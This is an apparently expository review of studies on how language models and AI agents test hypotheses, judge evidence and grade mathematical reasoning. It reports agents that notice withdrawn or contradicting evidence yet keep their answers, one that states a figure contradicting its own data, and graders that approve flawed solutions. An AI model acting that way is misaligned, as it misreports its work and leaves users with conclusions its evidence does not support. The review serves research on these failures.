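Jhaveri and colleagues had language models play a version of this game with new rules. One game starts from −9, 55, −71. All three numbers are odd, the middle one is the largest, the signs are mixed, and at least one number is a multiple of three. Any one of these properties could be the hidden rule. A model that guesses "odd numbers with the largest in the middle" and only tests triples of that kind may get "yes" for the rest of the game. Each model played 80 games of up to 45 turns, stating a guess and proposing a triple at each turn. The researchers checked whether each triple fit the guess by having a second language model translate the guess into a short program, which they ran on the triple.

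The results cover eleven models, counting three Qwen3 models twice, once answering directly and once in "thinking mode", where the model writes a long chain of thought first. All eleven made more compatible than incompatible tests. Without special instructions, success rates ranged from 6% for the smallest Qwen3 model answering directly to 73% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose ratio of incompatible to compatible tests was 0.66. Models with higher ratios generally found more rules, as was also true of people.

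The Qwen3 models complicate this pattern:

| Model | Success, answering directly | Success, thinking mode | Ratio, answering directly | Ratio, thinking mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 6% | 21% | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-14B | 23% | 34% | 0.72 | 0.19 |
| Qwen3-32B | 33% | 41% | 0.50 | 0.14 |

Thinking mode raised success in all three while the ratio fell. At a ratio of 0.15, only about 13 tests in 100 contradict the current guess. The longer chains of thought may have improved the guesses, but they didn't make the models more likely to try to refute them. This weakens the earlier suggestion that training on final answers will teach a model to check, at least for the kind of checking this game needs.

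Jhaveri and colleagues then borrowed two instructions that help people with Wason's task. "Think-in-Opposites" tells the player to propose a triple that is the opposite of the last one in some property. "Dual-Goal" tells the player to find two rules, one for triples called DAX and one for all the others, called MED. A triple that gets a "no" is then an example of MED, which gives the player a reason to look for such triples. With these instructions, average success rose from 42% to 56% for the six models in thinking mode. Among the five models that answered directly, Think-in-Opposites raised success from about 19% to 25%, while Dual-Goal lowered it to 13%.

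Because the researchers changed the instructions, this is better evidence than a correlation across models, in which stronger models might do better at everything. It still doesn't prove that refutation caused all of the improvement. Think-in-Opposites raised QwQ-32B's success rate from 50% to 59% but its ratio only from 0.36 to 0.37.

A model can also learn the habit. Jhaveri and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on the tests the models had proposed under the Think-in-Opposites instruction, then removed the instruction. The trained models did better at the number game and at the Blicket test, in which a player places objects on a machine to find out which ones switch it on. On the Blicket test, though, they improved less than untrained models did when given the instruction. The researchers also told models that their answers to hard mathematics problems were wrong and let them try up to five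 more times. On the 2025 problems of the AIME, an American school competition, the trained 8B model eventually solved 60%, while the original solved 33%. The 32B model improved from 73% to 80%, a gain small enough that it could be due to chance.

Bertolazzi and colleagues found a different pattern in some stronger models. In their version, the triples are words, such as three kinds of vertebrate, and the hidden rule is a broader category, such as "animals". GPT-5.2-Chat found the rule in 75% of games, the best result among 12 models. On average, only 27.3% of its tests in a game were confirming ones, meant to fit its guess. That is about 2.7 other tests for each confirming one, a higher ratio than that of Wason's most successful participants. In the models without a long chain of thought, 66% to 82% of tests were confirming, and none of these models found the rule in more than 41% of games.

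When GPT-5.2-Chat failed, the cause was often a poor guess. In 92% of its failed games, it proposed at least one rule about spelling, such as that all the words start with the same letter. So a tendency to confirm isn't inherent to language models, and a model that tests its hypotheses well can still fail because it hasn't thought of the right one.

### Agents in simulated laboratories

In a number game, the hypothesis and the test are explicit at every turn, but in research an investigator also has to notice that a claim needs testing. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues studied this in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026). They looked at agents, which are language models that can run programs or use instruments and read the results. An agent's scaffold is the software that passes messages between the model and its tools.

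They ran agents more than 25,000 times in eight scientific domains. Some tasks mostly required carrying out a known procedure, such as simulating a melting crystal. Others required finding something hidden, such as identifying the metal ions in a solution by adding reagents and watching for colour changes. The agents did well on guided procedures, but even the best combination of model and scaffold scored below 60% on the hardest versions of two tasks, identifying ions and working out a molecule's structure from its spectra.

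The researchers turned 626 traces, the written records of runs, into graphs of the reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled each message as a hypothesis, a test, evidence, a judgement and so on. It then drew arrows between the messages, for example from a hypothesis to its test, or from a piece of evidence to the judgement it informed. A program searched the graphs for predefined patterns. A hypothesis with no arrow to a test counted as an untested claim, and evidence with no arrow to anything later counted as ignored.

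Agents ignored at least one piece of evidence in 68% of traces and made an untested claim in 53%. They revised a hypothesis after evidence refuted it in only 26% of traces, and ran several independent tests of the same hypothesis in 7%.

In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was identifying a molecule from a spectrum that shows how many hydrogen atoms are in each kind of chemical environment. It suspected an isopropyl ester and simulated that compound's spectrum, which had six hydrogens at a position where the measured spectrum had three. This test was strict enough to rule out the ester, and the model read the result correctly, writing "So this isn't isopropyl ester". It then dismissed the mismatch as an error in the simulation and submitted the isopropyl ester as its answer.

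The percentages count traces in which a pattern occurs at least once, so 68% is not the share of evidence that agents ignored. A long run also has more chances to contain an ignored result than a short one. The labelling rules classed every reply from a tool as evidence, even a list of files, which may be one reason the rate was higher for routine procedures (82%) than for tasks that required testing hypotheses (60%). Nor is 26% a success rate for revision, because an agent whose first hypothesis was right had nothing to revise.

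The results for separate models help with this:

| Share of traces with | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some evidence ignored | 81% | 77% | 35% |
| A claim left untested | 48% | 44% | 72% |
| A hypothesis revised after refutation | 41% | 21% | 13% |
| A contradiction left unresolved | 23% | 24% | 8% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best performer, ignored evidence in more traces than the other models did, probably in part because it called more tools and so had more results to ignore. It also revised refuted hypotheses in more traces than it left contradictions unresolved, though one trace can contain both. That is a poor record for a scientist, but the revisions suggest that the model can tell when a claim has been refuted.

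The labelling model was told to leave out any item or arrow it was uncertain about. Claims count as untested and evidence counts as ignored when arrows are missing, so cautious labelling raises both rates. Three experts reviewed 25 traces and agreed with 95.7% of the labels, but this is stronger evidence that the arrows in the graphs are correct than that none are missing. An agent might also have used a result without writing that it had.

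### Is the model or the scaffold at fault?

Ríos-García and colleagues attribute these failings to the model and not to the software around it. They first gave each model a separate quiz on every domain, with some questions testing knowledge and others reasoning. From the answers they estimated abilities, using the standard formula

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a measures how sharply the question separates strong from weak models. They then predicted the agents' success from these abilities, the domain and difficulty of the task, the scaffold, and the length of the tool descriptions. Of the variation in success that the prediction explained, reasoning ability accounted for 41.4%, the domain and difficulty for 30.1%, and the scaffold for 1.5%.

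These shares describe success at the tasks, not how often agents ignored evidence. They also depend on which models and scaffolds the researchers compared. The three models ranged from GPT-4o, released in 2024, to Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, while the two scaffolds were similar. One had the model write its reasoning and tool calls in a single text, and the other used a structured format for the calls. Two scaffolds this similar could account for only a small share of the variation even if larger differences in scaffolding matter. Ríos-García and colleagues acknowledge that they left out more elaborate scaffolds, such as those with planners or debating agents.

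They do have a second argument, based on starting agents off with the first steps of an earlier successful run. This helped with routine procedures, but in ion identification and structure determination the agents improved only when they received nearly the whole solution. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) cite the 1.5% figure in arguing that better scaffolds won't be enough. Their position paper, *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, shares two authors with the study.

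Later work suggests a scaffold can matter more than this. In *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration*, Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) sorted the failures of a small model, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, on two sets of discovery tasks. In about a quarter of the failures, the model had recognised conflicting evidence but kept its belief. A scaffold reduced these failures without any change to the model. It made the model record its hypotheses, evidence and beliefs, much like the protocol in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026).

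### Withdrawn and reversed evidence

A trace shows what an agent wrote about the evidence, but the agent may not have based its answer on that evidence. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, tested this by changing the data and seeing whether the answer changed. They used 18 multiple-choice questions about gene activity in single cells and five models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, that were generally newer than those Ríos-García and colleagues used. For each question, they made one version of the data without the evidence for the correct answer and another in which the evidence pointed to a different option. They recalculated the relevant statistic on every file to make sure the edit had worked.

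One question asks which gene marked a type of cell that lines blood vessels in the human hamstring tendon, and the answer is PECAM1. When Zhang and Li deleted this gene from the data, the agents still chose it in all 16 runs. Claude Opus 5.5 noticed that the gene was missing but chose it as "the only option left". Claude Haiku 4.5 also chose it, although it reported in its three runs that the data couldn't support an answer. When the researchers instead swapped the values of PECAM1 and PAX7, a marker of muscle stem cells, the agents switched to PAX7 in only five of the 16 runs.

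Across all 18 questions, when evidence was withdrawn, the Claude agents said in 35% of runs that the data couldn't settle the question, but in 84% of those runs they still gave the original answer. When the evidence was reversed, they followed it in 61% of runs. They had answered 95% of the questions correctly with the original data, but on only 41% did they also respond to the withdrawal and follow the reversal. That figure was 35% for Opus 5.5 and 56% for the weaker Haiku 4.5, partly because Haiku more often switched answers without saying that evidence was missing.

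Zhang and Li call this noticing without acting. It resembles epistemic akrasia, which means holding a belief while judging that one has no justification for it. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (2026) discusses this in AI agents. But the agents in Zhang and Li's study had to choose an option, so their answers may not have reflected beliefs. A student who has ruled out three answers sensibly picks the fourth. When Zhang and Li added the option "the provided data are insufficient", the Claude agents chose the original answer less than half as often after a withdrawal, and they did just as well on the intact data.

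Most runs that kept the original answer after the swap never mentioned a conflict. Keeping PECAM1 can also be defended, because it is the true answer and a biologist who found a muscle marker in blood vessels might suspect a mislabelled file, but that biologist would mention the suspicion.

Each agent also had to report how far the data supported its answer, and these reports reflected the evidence better than the answers did. Of the Claude runs that kept the original answer after a reversal, 13% claimed full support, compared with 84% of the runs that followed the new evidence. This suggests that models can distinguish a supported answer from an unsupported one. In these runs, they often reported that the data didn't fully support an answer but gave it anyway.

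Prior knowledge seems to be a large part of the reason. The Claude agents answered 83% of the questions correctly with no data at all. For ten questions about genes, Zhang and Li replaced the genes' names with meaningless codes so the agents couldn't rely on memory. Accuracy without data fell from 87% to 27%, close to chance, and the share of runs that followed reversed evidence rose from 58% to 93%. The agents could evidently do the analysis, and they mostly followed it when they couldn't recall an answer.

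An agent can also reject one mistaken idea and keep another. In *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), five agents received a false statement about how signals from electrons and muons differ in a particle detector, and all five rejected it because their data contradicted it. One of them then defended its choice of measurement with a claimed spread of 10 to 15 nanoseconds, although its own data gave 6.73 nanoseconds.

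### Newer models and missing hypotheses

By the end of 2026, the models in these studies were no longer the strongest available. Two experiments from that autumn suggest that newer models have improved in some respects but still choose tests badly in others.

*SciGame* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could recover scientific formulas, including some altered for the test. In one condition the model received four fixed observations, and in another it designed its own experiments and stopped once it was confident enough. On altered formulas from papers published in mid-2026, choosing its own experiments raised the success rate of the stronger model, GPT-6 Astra, from 9.7% to 16.7%, while the older GPT-5.6 Terra fell from 8.3% to 1.4%. With fixed observations, none of the nine models recovered an altered version of a classic law, though on average they recovered the unaltered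 versions 58.6% of the time. Familiarity with the real law probably misled them, but success also required the exact formula, which is hard to infer from four observations.

*Asking the right question is key to AI discovery* (Cang, 2026) tested whether Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol could identify a curve that declined smoothly except for a narrow peak. The peak covered 7% of the range of one input and didn't appear in the starting data. In each of 12 rounds, a model proposed equations and chose two new points to measure. Choosing all 24 points at random would give an 82% chance (1 − 0.93²⁴) of measuring in the peak region at least once. Sonnet 5.5 measured there in 19 of 32 trials (59%), and GPT-6.1-Sol did so in one (3%). Sonnet 5.5 identified the curve in seven trials and GPT-6.1-Sol in none.

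GPT-6.1-Sol tended to measure where its leading equations disagreed most, which is standard advice for telling rival hypotheses apart, so it wasn't simply looking for agreement with a favourite guess. But all its equations were smooth curves, and they agreed in the region where all of them were wrong. A test that separates existing hypotheses may not help to find one that nobody has thought of. Cang's remedy is to spread the early measurements across the gaps in the data, even where every current hypothesis predicts the same thing.

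The models had no tools for calculation, and each round began with a fresh prompt containing the measurements and the best equations so far. A model that could run its own code might have spotted the gap. The study also didn't compare the models with people, who might have missed the peak as well.

Sonnet 5.5 usually revised its hypothesis once it found the anomaly. Cang ran 32 further trials with this model, bringing the total to 64. In 32 of the 64, the model measured at least one point inside the peak region. In 19 of the trials with a point inside the peak, the measurement differed from the smooth curve by at least ten times the measurement noise, and in 16 of those 19 an equation with a peak became the best fit. Sonnet 5.5 identified the curve in all ten trials in which it measured three or more positions across the peak, but in only one of the 22 with fewer.

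## Checking the reasons instead of the answer

An experiment can confirm a claim even when the argument that led somebody to it was worthless. The same thing happens in school mathematics. Suppose that a room measures 3 metres by 6 metres and a pupil has to work out how much carpet it needs. The pupil writes this (invented) solution:

1. To find the area, add up the four sides.
2. 3 + 6 + 3 + 6 = 18.
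3. The room needs 18 square metres of carpet.

The answer is right, because 3 × 6 is also 18. But step 1 is false, and for a room 4 metres by 6 metres the same method would give 20 square metres instead of 24. A solution is valid if every step follows from the question or from earlier steps, and this one isn't. A teacher who checked only the final answer would still give it full marks.

### Right answers with planted flaws

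*An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (Sun, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reasoning models mark like that teacher. Its dataset, VAIR (Valid Answer, Invalid Reasoning), has 1,001 solutions to mathematics problems, many of them at school level. Each solution ends in the right answer but contains one of four kinds of planted flaw.

| Flaw | How the researchers planted it | Solutions |
|---|---|---|
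| Missing premise | They deleted a fact from the question, so the solution relies on something nobody stated | 258 |
| Shuffled reasoning | They put the steps in random order | 259 |
| Missing reasoning | They deleted an essential step | 228 |
| Circular reasoning | Gemini 3 Flash wrote a solution that asserts the answer in learned language without deriving it | 256 |

A model might do badly on these solutions because it grades generously or because it can't do the mathematics. To rule out both explanations, Sun and colleagues added two control sets of 861 solutions each. In one, both the reasoning and the answer are right, and in the other both are wrong. The models were given six worked examples and told to judge the reasoning strictly, then graded every solution from 0 to 3. A grade counted as correct if a sound solution got 3 or a flawed one got less than 3, so a model didn't have to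 name the flaw.

Nine reasoning models took the test, and 195 American adults took a shorter version.

| | Solving the problems | Grading sound solutions | Grading solutions with wrong answers | Grading VAIR solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine models | 94.7% or above | 90.5% or above | 97.4% or above | 25.2% to 83.4% |
| People | 80.8% | 83.1% | 80.3% | 74.5% |

OpenAI's o1 had the lowest VAIR score and Claude Fable 5 had the highest. GPT 5 scored 51.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 78.9%. GPT 6 Astra did worse than Fable 5 on the flawed solutions, even though it withheld full marks from sound solutions more often than any other model.

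Sun and colleagues emphasise the gap between solving and grading, which is about 6 percentage points for people and up to 73 for the models. But a gap can also be small because someone solves fewer problems. Fable 5 graded better than the people did, even though they saw only problems derived from GSM8K, the easier of the two main sources. It caught more of the flaws and withheld full marks from at most 9.5% of the sound solutions, compared with about 17% for the people. Most of the other models caught fewer flaws than the people did.

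### Solving the problem again

Sun and colleagues attribute the failures partly to what they call answer confirmation bias, in which a grader works out the right answer, finds the same answer in the solution, and then checks the steps less strictly. This would be an unusually literal case of what Gilda and Gilda allege, since the model would be generating a solution when its task was to verify one.

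The graders' chains of thought contain examples. In one problem, a rider on a 60-mile bike trip stops first after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. The solution subtracts 20 from 60 to get 40, then states that the rider covered 25 miles between the stops. DeepSeek R1 noticed that the solution never mentions the 15 miles, but decided that the student must have subtracted them "internally" and gave full marks. GPT 5.4 recalculated every number in a solution whose steps were out of order. It remarked that the work was somewhat scrambled, but found no real logical flaw and also gave full marks.

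To see how common this was, the researchers had Claude Haiku 5.5 label each chain by whether the grader had solved the problem independently or followed the solution line by line, and by whether the grader had missed the flaw, excused it or penalised it. When a flawed solution reached the right answer, graders often solved the problem themselves, and often missed or excused the flaw.

These labels are only rough evidence. The researchers sorted 100 chains by hand, and Haiku agreed with them 73% of the time on how the grader worked and 75% of the time on how it treated the flaw. The researchers labeled 62 of the 100 graders as going line by line, so a program that always gave that label would have agreed with them 62% of the time. Haiku labeled 47 graders as solving the problem independently, while the researchers labeled 38 that way. Haiku's instructions also defined solving independently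 to include not looking properly at the student's steps, so the two kinds of label overlap. For the closed models, Haiku saw only a summary of the chain.

The length of the models' output also complicates the explanation. People spent less time grading than solving, but the models wrote more tokens grading VAIR solutions than solving problems. A grader that only solved the problem and compared answers shouldn't need much more text than a solver.

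### What the probes found

A chain of thought may not reflect the computation behind it, so Sun and colleagues also looked inside four models with public weights. As a model processes text, each layer of its network represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier that tries to read some property from those numbers. If h is the list of activations, the probe computes

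P(valid) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w · h + b)))

where the researchers choose the weights w and the constant b to fit examples whose validity they know. If the probe then works on new examples, the activations contain information about validity, although the model may not use it.

The researchers took the activations at the end of each solution, just before the model started grading. They trained the probe only on solutions the model had graded correctly, meaning sound ones it approved and flawed ones it rejected. For GPT-oss-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the probe was right on about 89% of new examples of these two kinds. On flawed solutions the model had approved, the probe was right less than half the time. Sun and colleagues conclude that a right answer can corrupt the model's representation of invalid reasoning.

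A simpler explanation is that the probe may have learned to predict the model's grade instead of the solution's validity, because the model had approved every sound solution and rejected every flawed one in the training examples. Such a probe would necessarily fail on flawed solutions that the model approved. The researchers also applied probes at ten points along the chain of thought. For flawed solutions that the model later approved, the estimated probability of validity rose from about 0.5 to above 0.8. The estimate would also rise this way if the probe were tracking the grade as the model settled on it.

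Training a probe on all three groups avoids this problem, but here Sun and colleagues report results that are hard to reconcile. In their main analysis, such a probe stays near chance on the flawed solutions that GPT-oss-20B approved. Their breakdown by type of flaw suggests otherwise:

| Flaw | GPT-oss-20B's grades | Probe on GPT-oss-20B | Qwen3-235B's grades | Probe on Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
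| Circular reasoning | 93.7% | 97.3% | 100.0% | 98.1% |
| Missing premise | 68.2% | 66.4% | 73.2% | 78.0% |
| Shuffled reasoning | 22.8% | 84.0% | 50.0% | 92.5% |
| Missing reasoning | 41.1% | 56.9% | 37.5% | 70.0% |

GPT-oss-20B caught 22.8% of the shuffled solutions, and the probe caught 84.0%. If both figures describe the same solutions, the probe caught at least 79% of those the model approved. That minimum applies if the probe caught every solution the model did, plus 61.2 of the remaining 77.2 percentage points.

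So the model had information about the scrambled order but still gave full marks, like the agents in Zhang and Li's study that detected missing evidence and kept their answer. However, a probe might detect scrambled text even if nothing in the model treats the scrambling as a logical fault. With missing premises, the probe did little better than the grades, so the models may have failed to detect the problem there.

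### Swapping the answer inside the model

Probes reveal only a correlation. To test whether the answer causes the approval, Sun and colleagues used activation patching, which replaces some of a model's activations during one run with activations from another. They took flawed solutions that a model had approved and made a copy of each with the answer raised by one, for example from 9 to 10. They ran the model on the copy and saved its activations at the answer. Then they ran it on the original, replaced its activations at the answer with the saved ones, and let it write its grade. The text still gave the right answer, but the model's internal representation at that point was of the wrong one.

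The table gives the share of approvals that turned into rejections. For comparison, the researchers also simply typed the wrong answer into the solution.

| Model | Wrong answer typed in | Activations swapped in all layers | Activations swapped in one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-20B | 69.8% | 55.6% | 14.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 80.5% | 80.5% | 47.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 50.5% | 52.2% | 27.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 87.3% | 85.6% | 44.1% |

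This is good evidence that the answer influences the grade, as it should, since a wrong answer is a reason to reject a solution. Answer confirmation bias is the narrower claim that a right answer keeps the grader from detecting or penalising flawed reasoning. In one published example, GPT-oss-20B approved a circular solution to an algebra problem. After the swap, it rejected the solution because a coefficient was 22 instead of 21, so it had detected the altered answer but still missed the circular argument. Rejection rates were also similar for all four kinds of flaw, as expected if the graders were reacting to the wrong answer.

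When the researchers typed a wrong answer into the solutions, Qwen3-4B still approved about half of them. Those solutions had neither a valid argument nor a right answer, so the model can't have approved them because their answers were right. A cleaner test would be to delete the answer from the solution and ask the grader to find the first step that doesn't follow.

### Models trained to score steps

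Process reward models can also have this problem, even though they score each step. Sun and colleagues tested three, and rejected a solution if the model judged any step wrong. The 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM caught 93.8% of solutions with wrong answers but only 67.8% of the VAIR solutions. It caught 91% of the circular arguments and 49% of the missing steps. It also rejected about a fifth of the sound solutions. When it missed a flaw, its scores were much like those for sound solutions through the last step.

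Sun and colleagues offer two conjectures about the cause. First, the model may give too little weight to earlier steps, and a step can look fine by itself even if an earlier one is missing or out of place. Second, the training labels may be unreliable, because developers often label a step as good if another model can continue from it to the right answer, and a strong model can repair a gap on the way.

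### Are the planted flaws really flaws?

The solution to the bike problem skips the line 40 − 15 = 25. Sun and colleagues define an invalid step as one that doesn't follow from the earlier steps or the premises of the question, but 25 miles does follow from the question, which gives all three distances. The solution is incomplete as an explanation, and a teacher could reasonably deduct a mark, but mathematicians often skip steps like this. None of the six worked examples given to the graders had a missing step, although the marking guide mentioned "logical leaps". The people in the study, who had the same guide and examples, graded these solutions with close to chance accuracy.

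Shuffled steps are different because the proof, though hard to read, still contains every line it needs, and a patient reader can put the lines in order. GPT 5.4 reasonably found no real flaw. But it had seen an example in which a shuffled solution earned only 1 out of 3, so it failed to follow its instructions, even if one disagrees with them.

A circular argument or an invented premise is a more serious fault, but some of the circular solutions are debatable too. One answers a question about a boy who has 60 toy vehicles, with twice as many cars as trucks. It talks at length about principles and describes 20 as the number that completes the set of 60 when doubled to represent the cars. GPT 6 Astra interpreted this as the equation t + 2t = 60 and gave the solution full marks. Sun and colleagues object that the student never wrote that equation. The grade was generous, but the solution does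 state the condition in words, and 20 satisfies it.

The scores depend heavily on these judgements. Circular arguments and missing premises account for 514 of the 1,001 solutions. A grader that caught all of them and approved everything else would score 51%, almost the same as GPT 5. GPT 5 surely didn't follow this exact pattern, but its score alone doesn't show that it overlooks serious faults. The low score of o1 is stronger evidence of overlooking them, because it caught only about 252 solutions in total and so must have missed more than half of the 514. Fable 5 missed about 166 solutions, all of which could be ones with shuffled or missing steps.

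The rise from 25.2% to 83.4% shows that poor grading isn't a fixed limit of language models, but the cause of the improvement is unclear. Sun and colleagues suggest that some developers may already have found ways to improve how their models evaluate reasoning, though a model could also score higher by following the marking guide more closely. They attribute poor grading to training that rewards right answers, but they didn't compare models trained in different ways.

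### Other tests of judging reasons

Newer models don't always do better at this. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, asked ten models to answer questions from several fields, including medicine and finance, and to give a correct answer with a deliberately wrong explanation. Each model then judged its own work. The score corrects for chance:

(agreement − chance) / (1 − chance)

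The average was 0.58. For a yes-or-no judgement, that means a model recognised its own bad explanation about 79% of the time. GPT-4o scored 1.00, and the newer GPT-5 scored −0.05, about the same as guessing. The samples were small, and a model that tried to write a bad explanation but wrote a good one would lose points for judging it correctly.

Graders do much better when they compare two solutions and one of them is absurd. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) used 500 pairs of solutions that both reach the right answer, so the answer can't help a judge to choose. GPT-4-Turbo had rewritten the better solution in each pair as nonsense. In one, the price of a pen depends on unicorn horns and a dragon's scale. Eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each option without writing any text, judged the pairs before and after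 the rewriting. The median drop in the probability of preferring the rewritten solution was 0.83. These models clearly don't accept any reasoning that reaches the right answer, though they could have rejected these solutions for their style alone.

### Right answers without a proof

Planted flaws can reveal what graders miss, but not how often models write flawed reasoning of their own and still get the answer right. Logic problems are useful for this because a program can check each step. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, gave ten models 1,083 problems, each with a list of premises and a conclusion to judge true or false. GPT-4o translated the 10,830 responses into formal logic. A theorem prover called Vampire then checked whether each step followed from the premises, and whether the correct steps together proved the answer. Right answers fell into four categories:

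| Does every step follow from the premises? | Do the correct steps prove the answer? | What this looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | A sound proof |
| No | Yes | A sound proof plus a mistake that it doesn't need |
| Yes | No | The question is whether Fiona is not big, and GPT-3.5 proves that Anne is big |
| No | No | A model makes up a fact and derives the answer from it |

Models with similar accuracy differed in how often they gave a proof. On the simplest set of problems, more than 96% of DeepSeek-R1's responses were sound proofs, while general models such as the small Llama 3.1 often gave right answers without one. Guesses are often right when there are only two possible answers, and some models tended to say "false" when they were unsure. The translation also limits the results. On FOLIO, a set of problems in more natural English, the method failed for 32% of the responses, and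 a mistranslated step can make good reasoning look bad. A response that leaves out an obvious premise may also count as having no proof, and the missing steps in VAIR raise the same dispute.

Zheng and colleagues also took 200 sound logical arguments, planted flaws in 150 of them and asked DeepSeek-R1 to judge all 200. For 50 of the flawed arguments, they only removed key steps and added irrelevant statements. R1 classified 92% of these correctly, but on VAIR it caught only 53.7% of the flawed solutions. The logic problems were artificial, and the added statements may have given the flaw away. Zheng and colleagues also asked separately whether each step was correct and whether the steps supported the answer, while Sun and colleagues asked for a single grade. Asking about the support directly may be part of the reason R1 did better.

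Checking only the answer can also reject good reasoning. *Correct Chains, Wrong Answers* reports that Claude Sonnet 4 made 31 errors on logic problems at one level of difficulty. In all 31 cases, it reasoned correctly and then stated the wrong answer.

Models reach right answers through invalid steps less often when the answer is hard to guess. In *Rewarding Novel Deductions*, Ali, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen3 model on zebra puzzles, in which the solver uses clues to fill in a whole grid of facts. They compared three versions of the training, all of which rewarded steps as well as the answer. In the solved puzzles, 95% to 99% of the steps that a logic program could read were valid. Given the length of the solutions, that is roughly one invalid step per solved puzzle in the worst version and one per five solved puzzles in the best.

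## How a wrong step affects the steps after it

The solved zebra puzzles show that a chain of thought can contain an invalid step and still end in the right answer. A familiar argument about long chains is based on the opposite assumption, that one wrong step makes everything after it wrong.

### The arithmetic of long chains

Suppose that each step in a chain is right with probability p, whatever came before, and that one wrong step always makes the final answer wrong. A chain of n steps then succeeds with probability

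p · p · … · p = pⁿ

To find the length at which the success rate falls to some level s, set pⁿ = s and take the logarithm of both sides. This gives n · ln(p) = ln(s), so

n = ln(s) / ln(p)

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's horizon length as the number of steps at which its chance of having made no mistake falls to a chosen level, s. With s = 0.5, it is the number of steps the model has an even chance of completing without a mistake.

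| Accuracy per step (p) | Steps at a 50% success rate | Steps at a 95% success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 | fewer than 1 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 5 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 51 |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 | 513 |

People have drawn opposite lessons from this formula. The computer scientist Yann LeCun made similar assumptions in a 2023 talk that included a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". Even if p is very close to 1, pⁿ shrinks towards zero as the chain gets longer. Sinha and colleagues point out that, by the same formula, a small improvement in p can make the horizon much longer. Raising p from 99% to 99.9% adds only 0.9 percentage points on a test of single steps, but it makes the horizon about ten times as long.

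The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant along the chain and that the model never repairs a mistake. It overestimates the chance of a correct answer if accuracy falls as the chain gets longer, and underestimates it if the model repairs some of its mistakes or reaches the answer without using the faulty step.

### Does accuracy stay constant?

In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023), Muru Zhang and colleagues gave an early argument that a hallucination, a false statement that a model presents as fact, can lead the model to make further false statements it would otherwise have avoided. They call this snowballing.

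A wrong step can also do damage without causing new mistakes. If a treasurer writes 250 euros instead of 240, every later balance will be off by ten euros, even if all the later additions are correct. The formula accounts for inherited mistakes because it counts any chain with a wrong step as a failure. Snowballing is worse because the first mistake leads to new ones, as if the treasurer began to add badly after seeing the error.

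To test whether a wrong step makes later steps more likely to be wrong, an experimenter has to score each step separately, and count it as right if it follows correctly from the previous one, even when the previous one was wrong. Measuring only how often the whole chain succeeds isn't enough, because that rate falls as chains get longer even when errors are independent. If each step has probability p of being right, a chain of n independent steps has probability pⁿ of being entirely right.

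Sinha and colleagues did this with a very simple task that required no planning or outside knowledge. They gave models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running sum. All the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models except the smallest in each family got the first turn right nearly every time. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. If its accuracy had stayed at 99% per turn, about 86% of its runs would have had no mistakes by then. The models did almost perfectly when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two of them, so the difficulty came from doing both while keeping track of the sum.

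Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on. This could have happened because the text was getting longer or because it contained more of the model's own mistakes. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, varied the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Every version had the same number of earlier turns, so any difference in accuracy came from the mistakes.

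Both explanations were partly right. Accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start even when the history contained no mistakes, and it fell further as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. Sinha and colleagues call this second effect self-conditioning, meaning that a model becomes more likely to make mistakes when its context already contains its own errors.

Larger models coped better with length but not with earlier mistakes. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), including DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history had no mistakes, but their accuracy dropped when it did. This is probably because developers train models to continue a text in the most probable way, and after a long list of wrong sums, another wrong sum is fairly probable. The same tendency is useful when someone gives a model a few worked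 examples to follow.

### Thinking, rechecking and trimming the context

Self-conditioning disappeared when the Qwen3 models wrote a long chain of thought before each answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 was about the same whether none or all of their earlier answers were wrong. Asking models not trained to reason this way to think step by step did not remove it.

Sinha and colleagues suggest two reasons. The first is that reinforcement learning may train a model to produce right answers instead of probable continuations. The second is that the conversation kept the model's earlier answers but not the chains of thought behind them, so the model approached each turn afresh. When they read the chains of thought, they found no references to earlier answers. The second reason would not apply within a single long chain of thought, where every mistake stays in the model's context. The experiment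 tested only whether mistakes in earlier answers affect later ones.

Telling models to check themselves worked less well. In each turn, the researchers asked the model to verify its previous sum and recalculate it from the beginning if necessary. The Gemma3 models improved at first, but the extra text used up the space for the conversation, and their accuracy then collapsed sooner. The Qwen3 thinking models barely improved and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while rechecking.

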